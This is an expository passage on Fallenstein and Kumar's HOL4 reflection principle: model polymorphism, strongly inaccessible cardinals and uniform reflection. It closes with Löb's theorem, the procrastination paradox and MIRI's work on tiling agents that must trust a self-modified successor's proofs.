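The interpretation of a polymorphic constant such as length takes the set assigned to its type variable as an argument. A constraint on length for lists of truth values therefore fixes only i "length" [{True, False}], the meaning of "length" for that one set.

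The program cannot constrain length at every type, because HOL has infinitely many types and its formulas cannot quantify over them. It only needs to constrain the finitely many instances of each constant in the input term, along with the instances of earlier constants that their definitions require. For every other set, the interpretation keeps the value from Kumar and colleagues' theorem. The proof that the axiom defining length is true therefore uses a certificate at each constrained set and that theorem at every other set.

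This scheme could break down if two types had the same set. Suppose a user defines a type coin with the elements heads and tails, and a type switch with the elements on and off. Without further precautions, ε might choose maps for both types whose images are the same two sets, a and b, with

- heads and on both mapped to a;
- tails and off both mapped to b.

Suppose the user's statement also mentions lists of coins and lists of switches. The program would then need i "list" [{a, b}] to be both the set that stands for coin lists and the set that stands for switch lists. But ε picks the maps for the two list types separately, so their ranges may differ. The choice operator leads to a similar conflict. Suppose that in outer HOL, εc. T is heads when c ranges over coins, and εw. T is off when w ranges over switches. Given the set {a, b} and the always-true predicate, the inner choice operator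 would have to return a for the coins and b for the switches.

The type labels that tag attaches rule this out, because they make the images of heads and on differ even if ε picked the same set for both. The sets for coin and switch are then different arguments to the interpretation, so the constraints apply to separate cases. The tags are necessary because the interpretation receives sets, not type names. In Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach's semantics, an interpretation receives the constant's name and the type expression itself, so coin and switch would remain distinct without labels.

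MIRI reported that polymorphism caused the most important of the unforeseen difficulties, but did not specify which part of the construction was responsible. Instances and tags are plausible candidates, since a reflection principle for a simpler system needs neither. Such principles are often studied in Peano arithmetic, a standard axiom system for the natural numbers, where every variable ranges over numbers and no constant has more than one instance. Fallenstein implemented the idea out of concern that work on the theory alone might give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie.

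### Well-formed maps for defined types

A certificate also assumes that to_inner is well-formed at each base type in the term. For a defined type, the program proves this from the corresponding fact about the type that represents it. For num, the representing type is ind.

- Suppose that to_inner Ind is well-formed. Call this map ina, and let x be its range.
- The function rep sends different numbers to different individuals, and it reaches exactly the individuals that satisfy isnum.
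- Applying rep and then ina therefore matches the numbers one-to-one with those members a of x for which isnum (ina⁻¹ a) holds.
- By the separation property, these members form a set in µ. At least one well-formed map from num to µ therefore exists.
- Since such a map exists, the one that ε picks is well-formed, and it remains so after tag labels its values.

ε need not pick the map from this argument. The set for num may therefore have nothing to do with the set for ind, and for this reason the program must override abs and rep together with num.

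The same step applies to a type whose representing type is itself a defined type. Each chain of representing types ends at bool, a type variable or ind, with function types along the way. Since bool and function types need no assumption, a type such as coin adds none if the user represents it by truth values. The only assumptions left are one for each type variable in the input and one for ind, which the program adds if the certificate did not already contain it.

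### The base context and Hilbert choice

The construction starts from a model of the base context, which contains bool, functions, equality, the definitions of the logical connectives and quantifiers, the type ind, Hilbert's choice operator ε and HOL's three axioms. The connectives and quantifiers pose no problem, because Kumar and colleagues proved that every model of their defining equations gives them their intended meaning.

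Fallenstein and Kumar replace the arbitrary infinite set previously chosen for ind with range (to_inner Ind), which must be infinite because ind is. The assumption that to_inner Ind is well-formed therefore also guarantees the infinite set that a model of HOL needs.

The choice operator has no defining equation, and HOL's axiom of choice does not determine many of its values. Kumar and colleagues interpreted the inner operator using outer HOL's ε on µ, which chooses among sets. But a certificate for a term that contains εn. T requires the image of the number that outer HOL's ε chooses. No axiom relates the choices ε makes at these two types.

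The program cannot fix the interpretation of the choice operator at a later update, because the operator belongs to the base context. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore strengthened the theorem about that context, proving that it has a model that satisfies any finite number of constraints on the choice operator. For example, a constraint might require the inner operator, at the set range (to_inner Num), to be the image of the outer ε for numbers. The choice axiom holds at that range because it holds for the outer ε.

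A constraint about num makes sense even though the base context does not yet contain num. The interpretation of ε takes any non-empty set in µ as its argument, and range (to_inner Num) is such a set whether or not the inner theory has a name for it. When num is defined later, the right choice operator is already in place. The tags also ensure that constraints for different defined types never concern the same set.

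### Why users cannot add axioms

Contexts also allow updates that add an axiom, and inner HOL checks only that the axiom is a well-formed formula of type bool. Fallenstein and Kumar's program does not support such updates, because a false axiom can leave the theory without a model.

HOL's three axioms entered the base context through this kind of update, and Kumar and colleagues justified each with a separate proof. Another axiom could be justified the same way, but no general procedure can justify every axiom. A user who wants inner proofs to rely on an extra assumption must therefore add it to the statement as a hypothesis.

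### From the numbers to Safe

For example, the input ∀t. Safe t 0 is true because 0 is not the successor of any number. It contains the constants ∀, Safe and 0 and the type num. Working backwards, the program finds that it must also constrain Suc, abs, rep, isnum, step and start. None of these is polymorphic, so each has one instance. None of the axioms in updates 1 to 6 contains ε, so the choice operator needs no constraint.

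Starting from a base model in which ind denotes range (to_inner Ind), the program then goes through the context:

| Update | What the program overrides | Outer theorems that the certificates carry inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | step and start, with their images | step is one-to-one and never returns start |
| 2 | isnum, with its image | the definition of isnum |
| 3 | num, with range (to_inner Num); abs and rep, with their images | abs (rep a) = a; isnum r = (rep (abs r) = r) |
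| 4 | 0, with its image | 0 = abs start |
| 5 | Suc, with its image | Suc = λn. abs (step (rep n)) |
| 6 | Safe, with its image | Safe = λt v. ¬(v = Suc t) |

At the third update it also proves that to_inner Num is well-formed, on the assumption that to_inner Ind is.

The input has no free variables, so any valuation works. For an input such as Suc x, the program would start with an arbitrary valuation and override it so that the inner variable "x" denotes to_inner Num x. It would similarly assign a type variable the range of the corresponding map.

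With s, i and v now fixed, the program proves the remaining assumptions of the certificate for ∀t. Safe t 0 and obtains

is_set_theory mem ∧ wf_to_inner (to_inner Ind) ⇒ termsem s i v ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝ = bool_to_inner (∀t. Safe t 0)

Here s is the signature of the inner context, i is the constrained model and v is the valuation. Both assumptions concern the size and structure of µ, and neither involves Safe or the numbers. The program doesn't need to decide whether the input is true. Given ∀t. Safe t 1, which is false because 1 = Suc 0, it would prove the corresponding equation, with False on both sides.

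## The large-cardinal assumption and the reflection theorems it yields

The certificate for ∀t. Safe t 0 holds under two assumptions, is_set_theory mem and wf_to_inner (to_inner Ind). Both are predicates written for this project, and it is hard to tell from their definitions how strong the assumptions are. Fallenstein and Kumar replace them with conditions on the size of µ alone, mainly that µ is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, a kind of infinity that set theorists have long studied.

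### Three conditions on the size of a type

A *cardinal* is the size of a collection, finite or infinite. HOL has no type that contains every size, so Fallenstein and Kumar state facts about size by comparing collections. They use a library of cardinals and ordinals that Michael Norrish and Brian Huffman built for HOL4. The formula s ≺ t means that s is strictly smaller than t, i.e. some one-to-one function maps s into t, but none maps t into s. The even numbers are not strictly smaller than the natural numbers, because doubling maps the natural numbers one-to-one into the even numbers.

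A collection here is a HOL predicate on µ, whereas a set is an element of µ. Every set corresponds to the collection of its members, but some collections may not correspond to any set.

A collection X is *regular* if nobody can build it by joining fewer than X parts, each of them smaller than X:

regular_cardinal X ⇔ ∀J g. J ⊆ X ∧ J ≺ X ∧ (∀j. j ∈ J ⇒ g j ⊆ X ∧ g j ≺ X) ⇒ ⋃ {g j | j ∈ J} ≺ X

The function g assigns a part of X to each member j of J, and ⋃ takes the union of these parts. The natural numbers are regular, because finitely many finite parts always have a finite union. The collection of all natural numbers, all sets of natural numbers, all sets of such sets, and so on without end is not regular, because it has only countably many layers, each smaller than the whole. This definition of regularity matches the textbook notion only under the axiom of choice, which HOL includes.

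X is a *strong limit* if it is larger than the power set of any smaller collection:

strong_limit_cardinal X ⇔ ∀x. x ⊆ X ∧ x ≺ X ⇒ P(x) ≺ X

Here P(x) is the set of all subsets of x. The natural numbers also satisfy this condition, since a set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets, and 2ⁿ is finite.

Finally, X is *uncountable* if no one-to-one function takes it into the natural numbers. The formal definition combines the three conditions:

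strongly_inaccessible X ⇔ regular_cardinal X ∧ strong_limit_cardinal X ∧ ¬countable X

According to the entry *inaccessible cardinal* in nLab, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, the conditions other than uncountability amount to closure under indexed unions and power sets. The size of the natural numbers meets these conditions, so only the uncountability requirement excludes it. That requirement is essential here because a universe no larger than the natural numbers would contain no infinite set as an element.

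### From a large type to a universe of sets

Fallenstein and Kumar's reduction theorem turns a type of this size into a universe of sets:

strongly_inaccessible U(:µ) ⇒ ∃mem. is_set_theory mem ∧ (∃z. is_infinite mem z) ∧ (∀c. c ≺ U(:µ) ⇒ ∃x. ∀a. a ∈ c ⇔ mem a x)

If µ is strongly inaccessible, some membership relation on µ satisfies the five set-theoretic properties and provides an infinite set. Under this relation, every collection of fewer than µ elements of µ is the collection of members of some set.

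The main lemma is that there is a bijection between the elements of µ and the subcollections of µ that are smaller than µ. For the natural numbers, the binary coding of finite sets is such a bijection.

For a strongly inaccessible µ, a counting argument yields the pairing. There are at least as many smaller subcollections as elements, since each element a has its own one-member collection {a}. The reverse bound uses a well-ordering of µ in which each element has fewer than µ predecessors, which exists by the axiom of choice. If a smaller subcollection s reached arbitrarily far up this ordering, the stretches up to each member of s would together cover µ. This would contradict regularity, since there would be fewer than µ stretches, each smaller than µ. Every smaller subcollection therefore lies below some element b. By the strong limit condition, the stretch below b has fewer than µ subcollections.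 There are µ choices of b, so the total number of smaller subcollections is at most µ times µ, which equals µ because µ is infinite.

With the pairing in hand, let mem a x mean that a belongs to the collection paired with x. The required properties follow:

- *Extensionality.* Different elements of µ go with different collections, so two sets with the same members are the same element.
- *Separation.* Any part of a smaller collection is itself smaller, so it goes with a set.
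- *Pairs.* A collection of two elements is smaller than an infinite type.
- *Unions.* A set has fewer than µ members, each of which has fewer than µ members of its own. By regularity, joining them gives a smaller collection.
- *Power sets.* A set has fewer than µ subsets by the strong limit condition, so the collection of these subsets goes with a set.
- *Infinity.* Since µ is uncountable, a countably infinite part of it is smaller than µ and goes with an infinite set.

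The remaining clause of the theorem holds by construction, because the pairing includes every smaller collection. The same argument works with the natural numbers in place of µ, except for the step for infinity. Fallenstein and Kumar do not claim that the proof is new, and set theorists have long known that an inaccessible cardinal gives a model of set theory. The HOL4 version adds a check that the formal predicate is_set_theory follows from the traditional assumption.

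### A stronger assumption than HOL needs

A model of HOL does not require an inaccessible cardinal. According to the logic's official manual, *The HOL System LOGIC* (Pitts 2024, dating back to 1991), the universe of sets must be closed under non-empty subsets, products of two sets and power sets. It must also contain an infinite set and have a way to choose an element from each of its sets. Pitts's example is the universe of non-empty sets formed "before stage ω + ω" of the standard hierarchy.

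That hierarchy starts with nothing and forms, at each stage, every set whose members are already available. The finite stages together give V(ω), the collection of hereditarily finite sets, which are the sets that the binary coding represents. Its power set is V(ω+1), the power set of that is V(ω+2), and so on. V(ω+ω) contains everything that appears in V(ω+n) for some natural number n. The power set of any set in V(ω+ω) appears a stage or two after the set itself, so it is also in V(ω+ω). V(ω+ω) also contains infinite sets and satisfies all the axioms of Zermelo's original set theory, as Kumar and colleagues require.

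V(ω+ω) is uncountable and a strong limit, but it is not regular, because it is the union of countably many smaller collections, V(ω), V(ω+1), V(ω+2), and so on. The axiom Harrison added to HOL Light posits a size above that of the natural numbers and closed under power sets, which covers the first two conditions but not regularity. Harrison gives the size of V(ω+ω) as an example that satisfies it. A universe µ with an infinite set cannot be smaller, since it also contains the power set of that set, the power set of the power set, and so on, and together these are as large as V(ω+ω).

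The same example shows why HOL cannot construct even this smaller universe. Eddy Westbrook asked on the Isabelle prover's mailing list whether one could define a type large enough to hold copies of nat, nat → bool, (nat → bool) → bool, and so on. Brian Huffman replied that HOL would need new axioms for this. In the standard model, each HOL type denotes a set in V(ω+ω). Every such set appears in V(ω+n) for some n, so none is as large as the whole sequence. In a mailing-list exchange with Kumar (2015), *Embedding Z (or other ZFC fragments) in HOL*, Roger Bishop Jones likewise said that HOL is strictly weaker than Zermelo's set theory. He suggested that a strengthened axiom of infinity would close the gap.

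Regularity adds the axiom of *replacement*, which distinguishes Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory from Zermelo's. Under this axiom, replacing each member of a set with some object yields another set. It fails in V(ω+ω), where replacing each number n with V(ω+n) gives a countable collection, but no stage before V(ω+ω) contains all of its members. In a strongly inaccessible µ, the result is always smaller than µ, and so is always a set. HOL does not need replacement, because the meaning of any one HOL type needs only finitely many power sets beyond the sets that interpret its base types. Kumar and colleagues omitted replacement from is_set_theory for that reason. Homeier's *Set theory axioms* (2016) extends the specification to include it, for a planned model of a different logic, HOL-Omega. Homeier needed replacement to define constructions such as dependent function spaces, in which the type of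 a function's result varies with its argument.

Assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists is considerably stronger than assuming that V(ω+ω) exists. The usual axioms of set theory, Zermelo–Fraenkel with choice (ZFC), prove that V(ω+ω) exists but, if consistent, cannot prove that a strongly inaccessible cardinal does. The sets formed before such a stage satisfy all of ZFC, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency.

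Fallenstein and Kumar prove only that inaccessibility implies is_set_theory and infinity, and they leave a size condition equivalent to those assumptions for future work. Their aim was to build confidence in the specification of set theory. A mistake in a list of axioms can make it contradictory, and every theorem that assumes it would then be vacuously true. The hereditarily finite sets rule this out only for the five properties other than infinity. The reduction theorem shows that the complete list is satisfiable if strongly inaccessible cardinals exist, an assumption that set theorists have examined far more thoroughly than anyone has examined is_set_theory. MIRI described the result as deriving the model of set theory from "a simpler axiom", which is simpler to state but logically stronger.

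Fallenstein and Kumar's derivation includes an intermediate version of the reflection theorem that assumes only is_set_theory and the well-formed map for ind. A reader who distrusts inaccessible cardinals and needs only a single reflection theorem can stop at that version and lose little.

### From provability to truth, line by line

Let φ be the input ∀t. Safe t 0, let thy be the theory of the user's context, and let s, i and v be the signature, constrained model and valuation that the automation has built. Assume is_set_theory mem, wf_to_inner (to_inner Ind), and (thy, []) |- ⌜φ⌝, which means that φ has an inner proof.

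1. By the soundness theorem, (thy, []) |= ⌜φ⌝. The formula is true in every model of thy under every valuation.
2. The constrained interpretation i is a model of thy, and v is a valuation. Hence termsem s i v ⌜φ⌝ = True.
3. By the certificate theorem, termsem s i v ⌜φ⌝ = bool_to_inner φ. Hence bool_to_inner φ = True.
4. By definition, bool_to_inner φ is True if φ holds and False if it does not. True and False are different sets, so φ holds.

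The result is

is_set_theory mem ∧ wf_to_inner (to_inner Ind) ⇒ (thy, []) |- ⌜φ⌝ ⇒ φ

The implication from provability to φ no longer contains termsem, i, v or mem. It therefore follows if any suitable membership relation exists, and the reduction theorem provides one when µ is strongly inaccessible.

The assumption about ind follows from the bound U(:ind) ≺ U(:µ). Under this bound, there is a one-to-one function from ind into µ whose image is smaller than µ. By the reduction theorem, the elements of this image are exactly the members of some set. The function is therefore a bijection from ind to the members of a set, as wf_to_inner requires. Since a well-formed map exists, the operator ε picks one. The bound has to be a separate condition because nothing in HOL, including its axiom of infinity, prevents ind from being as large as µ or larger.

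With both assumptions replaced, the reflection theorem reads

strongly_inaccessible U(:µ) ∧ U(:ind) ≺ U(:µ) ⇒ (thy, []) |- ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝ ⇒ ∀t. Safe t 0

HOL cannot prove the hypothesis for any particular type, so the user must keep it as an assumption in theorems or add an axiom that introduces such a type. HOL also cannot refute the hypothesis if strongly inaccessible cardinals are consistent with ZFC. In a set theory with such a cardinal, HOL has a model where the hypothesis is true, with a type of exactly that size and a countable ind.

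### Type variables, and why µ may not be one of them

If the input contains a type variable, the theorem has one more bound. An example is the statement that reversing a list over an arbitrary type α twice gives back the same list. The certificate assumes a well-formed map from α into µ, which exists whenever U(:α) ≺ U(:µ), by the same argument as for ind. A user can later replace α by num or bool, and a large enough µ satisfies the bound.

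If the list elements have type µ itself, the bound becomes U(:µ) ≺ U(:µ), which means that no one-to-one function maps µ into µ. The identity is such a function, so the assumption is false. The program would still return a theorem, but its hypothesis would be false, so it would establish nothing about µ. This is the Russell-style argument that µ has no copy inside itself, stated in terms of size.

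The restriction applies to µ, the type variable that serves as the universe. A user can obtain a usable theorem by stating the same fact about a fresh type variable ν, but the theorem then concerns two types, and µ must be larger than ν.

### A true input and a false one

Safe t v means v ≠ Suc t. At v = 0, the input ∀t. Safe t 0 is true and provable in inner HOL, because in the context built from step and start, the property that step never returns start implies that Suc t never equals 0. The reflection theorem for this input is correct but unimportant, since one can prove its conclusion directly in HOL without a large type.

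At v = 1 the input ∀t. Safe t 1 is false, and the automation returns the theorem

strongly_inaccessible U(:µ) ∧ U(:ind) ≺ U(:µ) ⇒ (thy, []) |- ⌜∀t. Safe t 1⌝ ⇒ ∀t. Safe t 1

The theorem is still true for this false input. Since its last part is false, the theorem implies that under the two conditions on size, ⌜∀t. Safe t 1⌝ has no proof in thy. An inconsistent theory proves every formula, so if this one has no proof, thy is consistent. Conversely, inner HOL can refute ⌜∀t. Safe t 1⌝ by taking t to be 0, so a proof of it would produce a contradiction. Given the conditions on size, the theorem for the false input is therefore equivalent to the consistency of thy. By Gödel's second theorem, HOL could not prove it without an extra assumption.

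Fallenstein and Kumar note that their automation works for any input that does not mention µ, even if no one knows whether the input is true. The theorem shows only that φ is true if it is provable in inner HOL. If φ has no proof there, the theorem does not show whether φ is true or false.

### One theorem for every number

The inputs with v = 0 and v = 1 required two runs of the program, so covering every number this way would take infinitely many. A single run on ∀t. Safe t v, with v free, would produce a theorem that requires too strong an inner proof. A free variable in a provable formula is implicitly universally quantified, so an inner proof of ⌜∀t. Safe t v⌝ would have to establish the claim for all values of v together. If thy is consistent, no such proof exists, since the claim is false at 1. The theorem would therefore be of no use for v = 0, although inner HOL can prove that case.

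*Uniform reflection*, which the logician Solomon Feferman studied in the 1960s, asks for a proof about the relevant number only. To state it, one needs a formula of inner HOL that depends on the value of an outer variable. Fallenstein and Kumar define a function

quote : num → term

which takes a number and returns the syntax tree of its numeral. For 0 it returns ⌜0⌝, for 1 it returns ⌜Suc 0⌝, for 2 it returns ⌜Suc (Suc 0)⌝, and so on. Write v̄ for the numeral that quote produces from v. The tree ⌜∀t. Safe t v̄⌝ then changes with v. When v is 1 it is ⌜∀t. Safe t (Suc 0)⌝, and it contains no variable called "v".

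Quotation in general is not a HOL function, but quote can be one because it maps each number to one standard tree, however the number is written, so both 1 and Suc 0 map to ⌜Suc 0⌝.

The certificate theorem extends to these numerals because, in the constrained model, the meaning of quote n is to_inner Num n. This follows by induction on n:

- The tree ⌜0⌝ denotes the image of 0, because the model assigns that meaning to the constant.
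- If quote n denotes the image of n, then applying ⌜Suc⌝ to it yields the image of Suc n, by the rule for applications. This tree is quote (Suc n).

The input with a free variable v has a certificate under any valuation that sends the inner variable to to_inner Num v. Putting the numeral in the variable's place leaves the meaning unchanged, because both denote the same set. The four-step derivation then works as before and gives

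strongly_inaccessible U(:µ) ∧ U(:ind) ≺ U(:µ) ⇒ ∀v. (thy, []) |- ⌜∀t. Safe t v̄⌝ ⇒ ∀t. Safe t v

The quantifier ∀v is outside the quotation, in outer HOL, so the proofs for different numbers may have nothing in common, and no single inner proof has to cover them all. With this definition of Safe, ∀t. Safe t v is false for every positive v, since t can be v − 1. The theorem therefore implies that 0 is the only number for which a proof exists.

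In practice, a uniform theorem helps with numbers that nobody can name in advance. If v is the code number of a program that someone will write next year, a HOL4 user cannot run the automation on it today, but a uniform theorem proved today already covers it. Once a checker accepts a proof about that program, the fact is therefore established for the program itself.

### Why the theorem cannot be used twice in a row

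Fallenstein and Kumar call the principle asymmetric, because the inner proofs may not use the outer assumption that a strongly inaccessible type exists.

The asymmetry does no harm if the inner proof concerns numbers and ordinary programs, but it matters when the inner reasoner also uses reflection. If the inner reasoner learns that a third party has a proof of ψ and applies the reflection theorem, it can prove only "if a strongly inaccessible type exists, then ψ", because the theorem assumes such a type. The outer reasoner must then reflect this conditional.

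One might feed the program the formula strongly_inaccessible U(:µ) ⇒ ψ. This contains µ, so the resulting theorem assumes U(:µ) ≺ U(:µ) and is useless. Using a fresh variable ν, the input becomes strongly_inaccessible U(:ν) ⇒ ψ, and the program returns a theorem with satisfiable assumptions. If one sets aside the conditions on ind, and ψ contains no type variables, the theorem amounts to

strongly_inaccessible U(:µ) ∧ strongly_inaccessible U(:ν) ∧ U(:ν) ≺ U(:µ) ⇒ (thy, []) |- ⌜strongly_inaccessible U(:ν) ⇒ ψ⌝ ⇒ ψ

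Here thy must also contain the definition of strongly_inaccessible, which the automation treats like any other user-defined constant. Because µ contains a copy of ν, the inner hypothesis about ν means the same as the outer one.

The inner reasoner may now assume one strongly inaccessible type, but the outer reasoner has to assume two, one larger than the other. A gap in strength remains between them, as Gödel's theorem requires. If the third party also wanted to use reflection, it would need one such type, the inner reasoner two and the outer reasoner three. A system that starts with ten nested inaccessible types can support a chain of ten such steps, and the last reasoner in the chain cannot use the theorem to trust anyone's proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar get around this with a hierarchy of assumptions called LCA, which keeps the gap between neighbouring levels but makes the number of levels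 a variable.

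## Why a system cannot simply trust its successor's proofs

Suppose a program may act only after checking a proof that the action is safe, and it could replace itself with a faster version that follows the same rule. Approving the replacement is itself an action, so the program first needs a proof that the new version will behave safely. If it could predict each of the new version's choices, it would have little use for a replacement. It therefore has to reason about proofs that nobody has found yet, and show that whatever the new version proves safe is in fact safe.

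Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* and refined their work with others at two MIRI workshops. Their *tiling* agents approve the construction of highly similar agents, so the same design repeats across generations. Model polymorphism grew out of attempts to overcome the difficulty they encountered.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) defines such an agent precisely. The agent has a *fallback policy*, which gives a default action for every observation (doing nothing, for example), and a *suggester*, an intelligent program that its designers do not fully trust. The suggester may propose a different action, along with a proof in a formal theory T that this action has at least as high an expected utility (the value of the possible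 outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) as the default. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and the default otherwise. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

Some actions change the agent's own code. Suppose one of them would give the agent a new suggester, a new fallback policy, and a theory T′ in which to check proofs. Let G(a) mean that action a is at least as good as the new default in the situation the new version will face. By inspecting the code, the old agent can prove in T that the new version will either take the default or take an action a for which T′ proves G(a). G holds trivially for the default. For the other actions, the old agent needs

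for every a: □T′ ⌜G(ā)⌝ → G(a)

where □T′ ⌜φ⌝ means that φ has a proof in T′. This is uniform reflection for G, with T in the outer role and T′ in the inner one. If T proves it, and also proves that the new fallback policy is no worse than the old one, the agent can approve the change. The most ordinary kind of change leaves the proof checker alone, so that T′ is T.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

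Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □T ⌜φ⌝ → φ, then T proves φ. The theorem applies to any theory that has a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction, as Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, points out. The general case follows from Gödel's in four steps:

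1. Suppose T proves □T ⌜φ⌝ → φ, and let U be T with ¬φ as an extra axiom.
2. U proves that φ has no proof in T, because such a proof would make φ true.
3. A contradiction in U would yield a proof of φ in T. U can carry out this argument, so U proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem U is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

Let T′ be T, and suppose that T proves the reflection principle the agent needs. By Löb's theorem, T then proves G(a) for every action a, including the disastrous ones. As Fallenstein and Soares remark, the new fallback policy would then be the worst of all possible policies. A sound theory proves this only if it is true. An agent with a sound theory therefore cannot use this argument to approve a successor with the same theory, even when the change is plainly harmless. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

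The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares found a further difficulty with this design. Without a rewrite, the machine keeps its current proof checker, and it cannot prove that the checker's theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the checker might accept a proof of anything, and the suggester might happen to propose the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite.

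### The procrastination paradox

Adding the missing trust as an axiom fails, because a theory that extends ZFC and includes reflection for itself is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use an example without self-referential sentences to show what can go wrong. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, which is its default, or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

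Consider the case for doing nothing:

- At the next step, the agent will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is just as good.
- If it presses the button, the goal is met.
- If it has a proof, the axiom guarantees that the conclusion is true, so someone will press the button eventually.

Waiting is therefore as good as pressing, and the agent waits. Every later step is identical, so it never presses the button.

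If T is ZFC, the third point fails, because ZFC does not imply that its own proofs are correct. The agent cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the procrastination paradox in ZFC. They also stress that enough trust in a successor, in any form, allows the faulty reasoning. A remedy for the obstacle has to let the agent approve good successors without letting it put off its task forever.

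### Belief and probability in place of proof

One objection, raised in online discussion of the tiling work, is that no obstacle exists. Every agent that acts on proofs already relies on the soundness of its logic L. It cannot prove this soundness, because rules of inference do not determine what formulas refer to in the world. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reach false conclusions by valid deduction. On this view, the agent's reliance on L is a *metalogical belief*, held outside L, that covers every proof in L, so an agent that acts on its own proofs would have no reason to doubt its successor's.

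A critic replied that being able to check a successor's proofs doesn't solve the problem, because the agent must decide whether to build the successor before those proofs exist. If the agent adopts "L is sound" as an axiom, it gets a stronger logic L′. It can then trust successors that use L, but not successors that, like the agent itself, use L′. To trust those, L′ would need an axiom that all of L′ is sound, including that axiom, and this would make L′ inconsistent.

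The defender then proposed that both agents reason in L′ and accept only proofs in L as grounds for action. The critic answered that this restricts the successor to a weaker logic, and that a builder under the same restriction cannot justify building it. The defender used "trust" to mean accepting valid proofs, while the critic used it to mean handing over important tasks. The critic later admitted being too stubborn about that definition.

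The objection explains why human designers can reasonably rely on a checker whose soundness they cannot prove within its own logic, but it is less clear how the belief helps the agent. If the belief plays no part in choosing actions, the obstacle remains. If "the successor acts only on proofs in L" counts as a sufficient reason to build a successor, the agent with the button may always leave its code unchanged and wait, which brings back the paradox.

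Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to get around the obstacle suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically, but note that he did not show that such agents tile. They sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. These results offer a way forward for probabilistic reasoners, but an agent that requires proofs, or a prover such as HOL4, still needs a theory that can supply them.

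### Theories that trust weaker theories

Logicians studied sequences of theories with the required trust long before anyone applied them to agents. In 1939 Alan Turing took a theory S₀ and formed S₁ by adding the axiom that S₀ is consistent, then S₂ by adding the axiom that S₁ is consistent, and so on. He continued past the finite stages by combining the theories reached so far. Harrison recounts that, starting from Peano arithmetic, these theories together prove every true statement of the form "all numbers have property P", where a computation can check P for each number. Feferman later added uniform reflection instead of consistency at each stage, and the resulting theories together prove every true statement of number theory.

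The starting theory must be more than consistent. If S is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so is the theory T formed by adding the axiom "S is inconsistent" to S. But adding the axiom "T is consistent" to T produces a contradiction, since T's consistency implies S's consistency. The construction is safe if the starting theory is *1-consistent*, meaning that whenever it proves that some number has a checkable property, such a number exists.

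Turing and Feferman used these sequences to reach stronger theories. A chain of successors has to move toward weaker ones, because each theory proves reflection only for those below it. In the simplest case, described by Fallenstein and Soares, T₀ is ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ together with uniform reflection for Tₙ. All these theories are consistent, assuming ZFC and a strongly inaccessible cardinal. The levels run out, as they do with a fixed stock of nested inaccessible types. An agent that starts with T₇ reaches T₀ after seven rewrites, and the argument cannot justify another.

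An agent that starts at an infinite stage can still rewrite itself only finitely many times. From the first infinite stage, it must choose a successor at some finite stage, and that choice fixes how many rewrites remain. More generally, the stages correspond to ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The successors also become weaker reasoners. In the hydra game, a player repeatedly cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player eventually wins with any strategy. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each height of hydra, but not for all heights in a single theorem. Adding uniform reflection for Peano arithmetic as an axiom makes the general statement provable, because it is then enough to know that every individual case has a proof. An agent that passes from the stronger theory to Peano arithmetic can no longer prove the general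 statement.

Large cardinals can provide the same kind of levels. An external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) called it "folklore" that a system needs some stratification to check its own proofs soundly. The reviewer cited Bruno Barras's *Sets in Coq, Coq in Sets* (2010), which had already used inaccessible cardinals for this purpose. Coq is a prover based on type theory, with an infinite series of nested universes of types. In a set-theoretic model, an inaccessible cardinal can provide the set that represents a universe, so modeling more universes requires more inaccessible cardinals.

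### Whether a finite tower is enough

An internal reviewer for Open Philanthropy thought there were easier solutions than those MIRI pursued. Agents could produce new agents "up to any finite depth" if their designers added enough reflection axioms. Alternatively, a modular agent might improve some of its components as long as these kept certain fairly weak properties. The reviewer accepted that MIRI knew of these options and could reasonably find them unsatisfying.

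Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help. He granted that finite approaches help "in a sense", but said that MIRI saw the failure of self-reference as a symptom of a gap in current models of abstract reasoning and hoped to learn about that gap by studying the failure. MIRI was not worried that someone would build a real arithmetical agent and be unwilling to pick a large number.

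The two sides agree on the mathematics. If the designers of a system know that it will replace itself at most a thousand times, a tower of a thousand levels is enough, and the axioms for all the levels follow one pattern. Whether that settles the matter depends on whether one wants a working system or an account of self-trust. Even for a working system, the tower has the drawback that each generation uses a different theory. If a system proves in T₇ that its successor is safe, the successor cannot use that proof because it has only T₆, so the designers would need one argument that works at every level.

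### Rules that add no theorems

The agent needs a reflection principle, which is the implication "if φ is provable, then φ". A *reflection rule* is weaker, because it yields φ only once the system has proved that φ is provable. Harrison explains that adding such a rule to a 1-consistent system gives no new theorems. "φ has a proof" means that a number with a checkable property exists, so if a 1-consistent system proves it, φ does have a proof.

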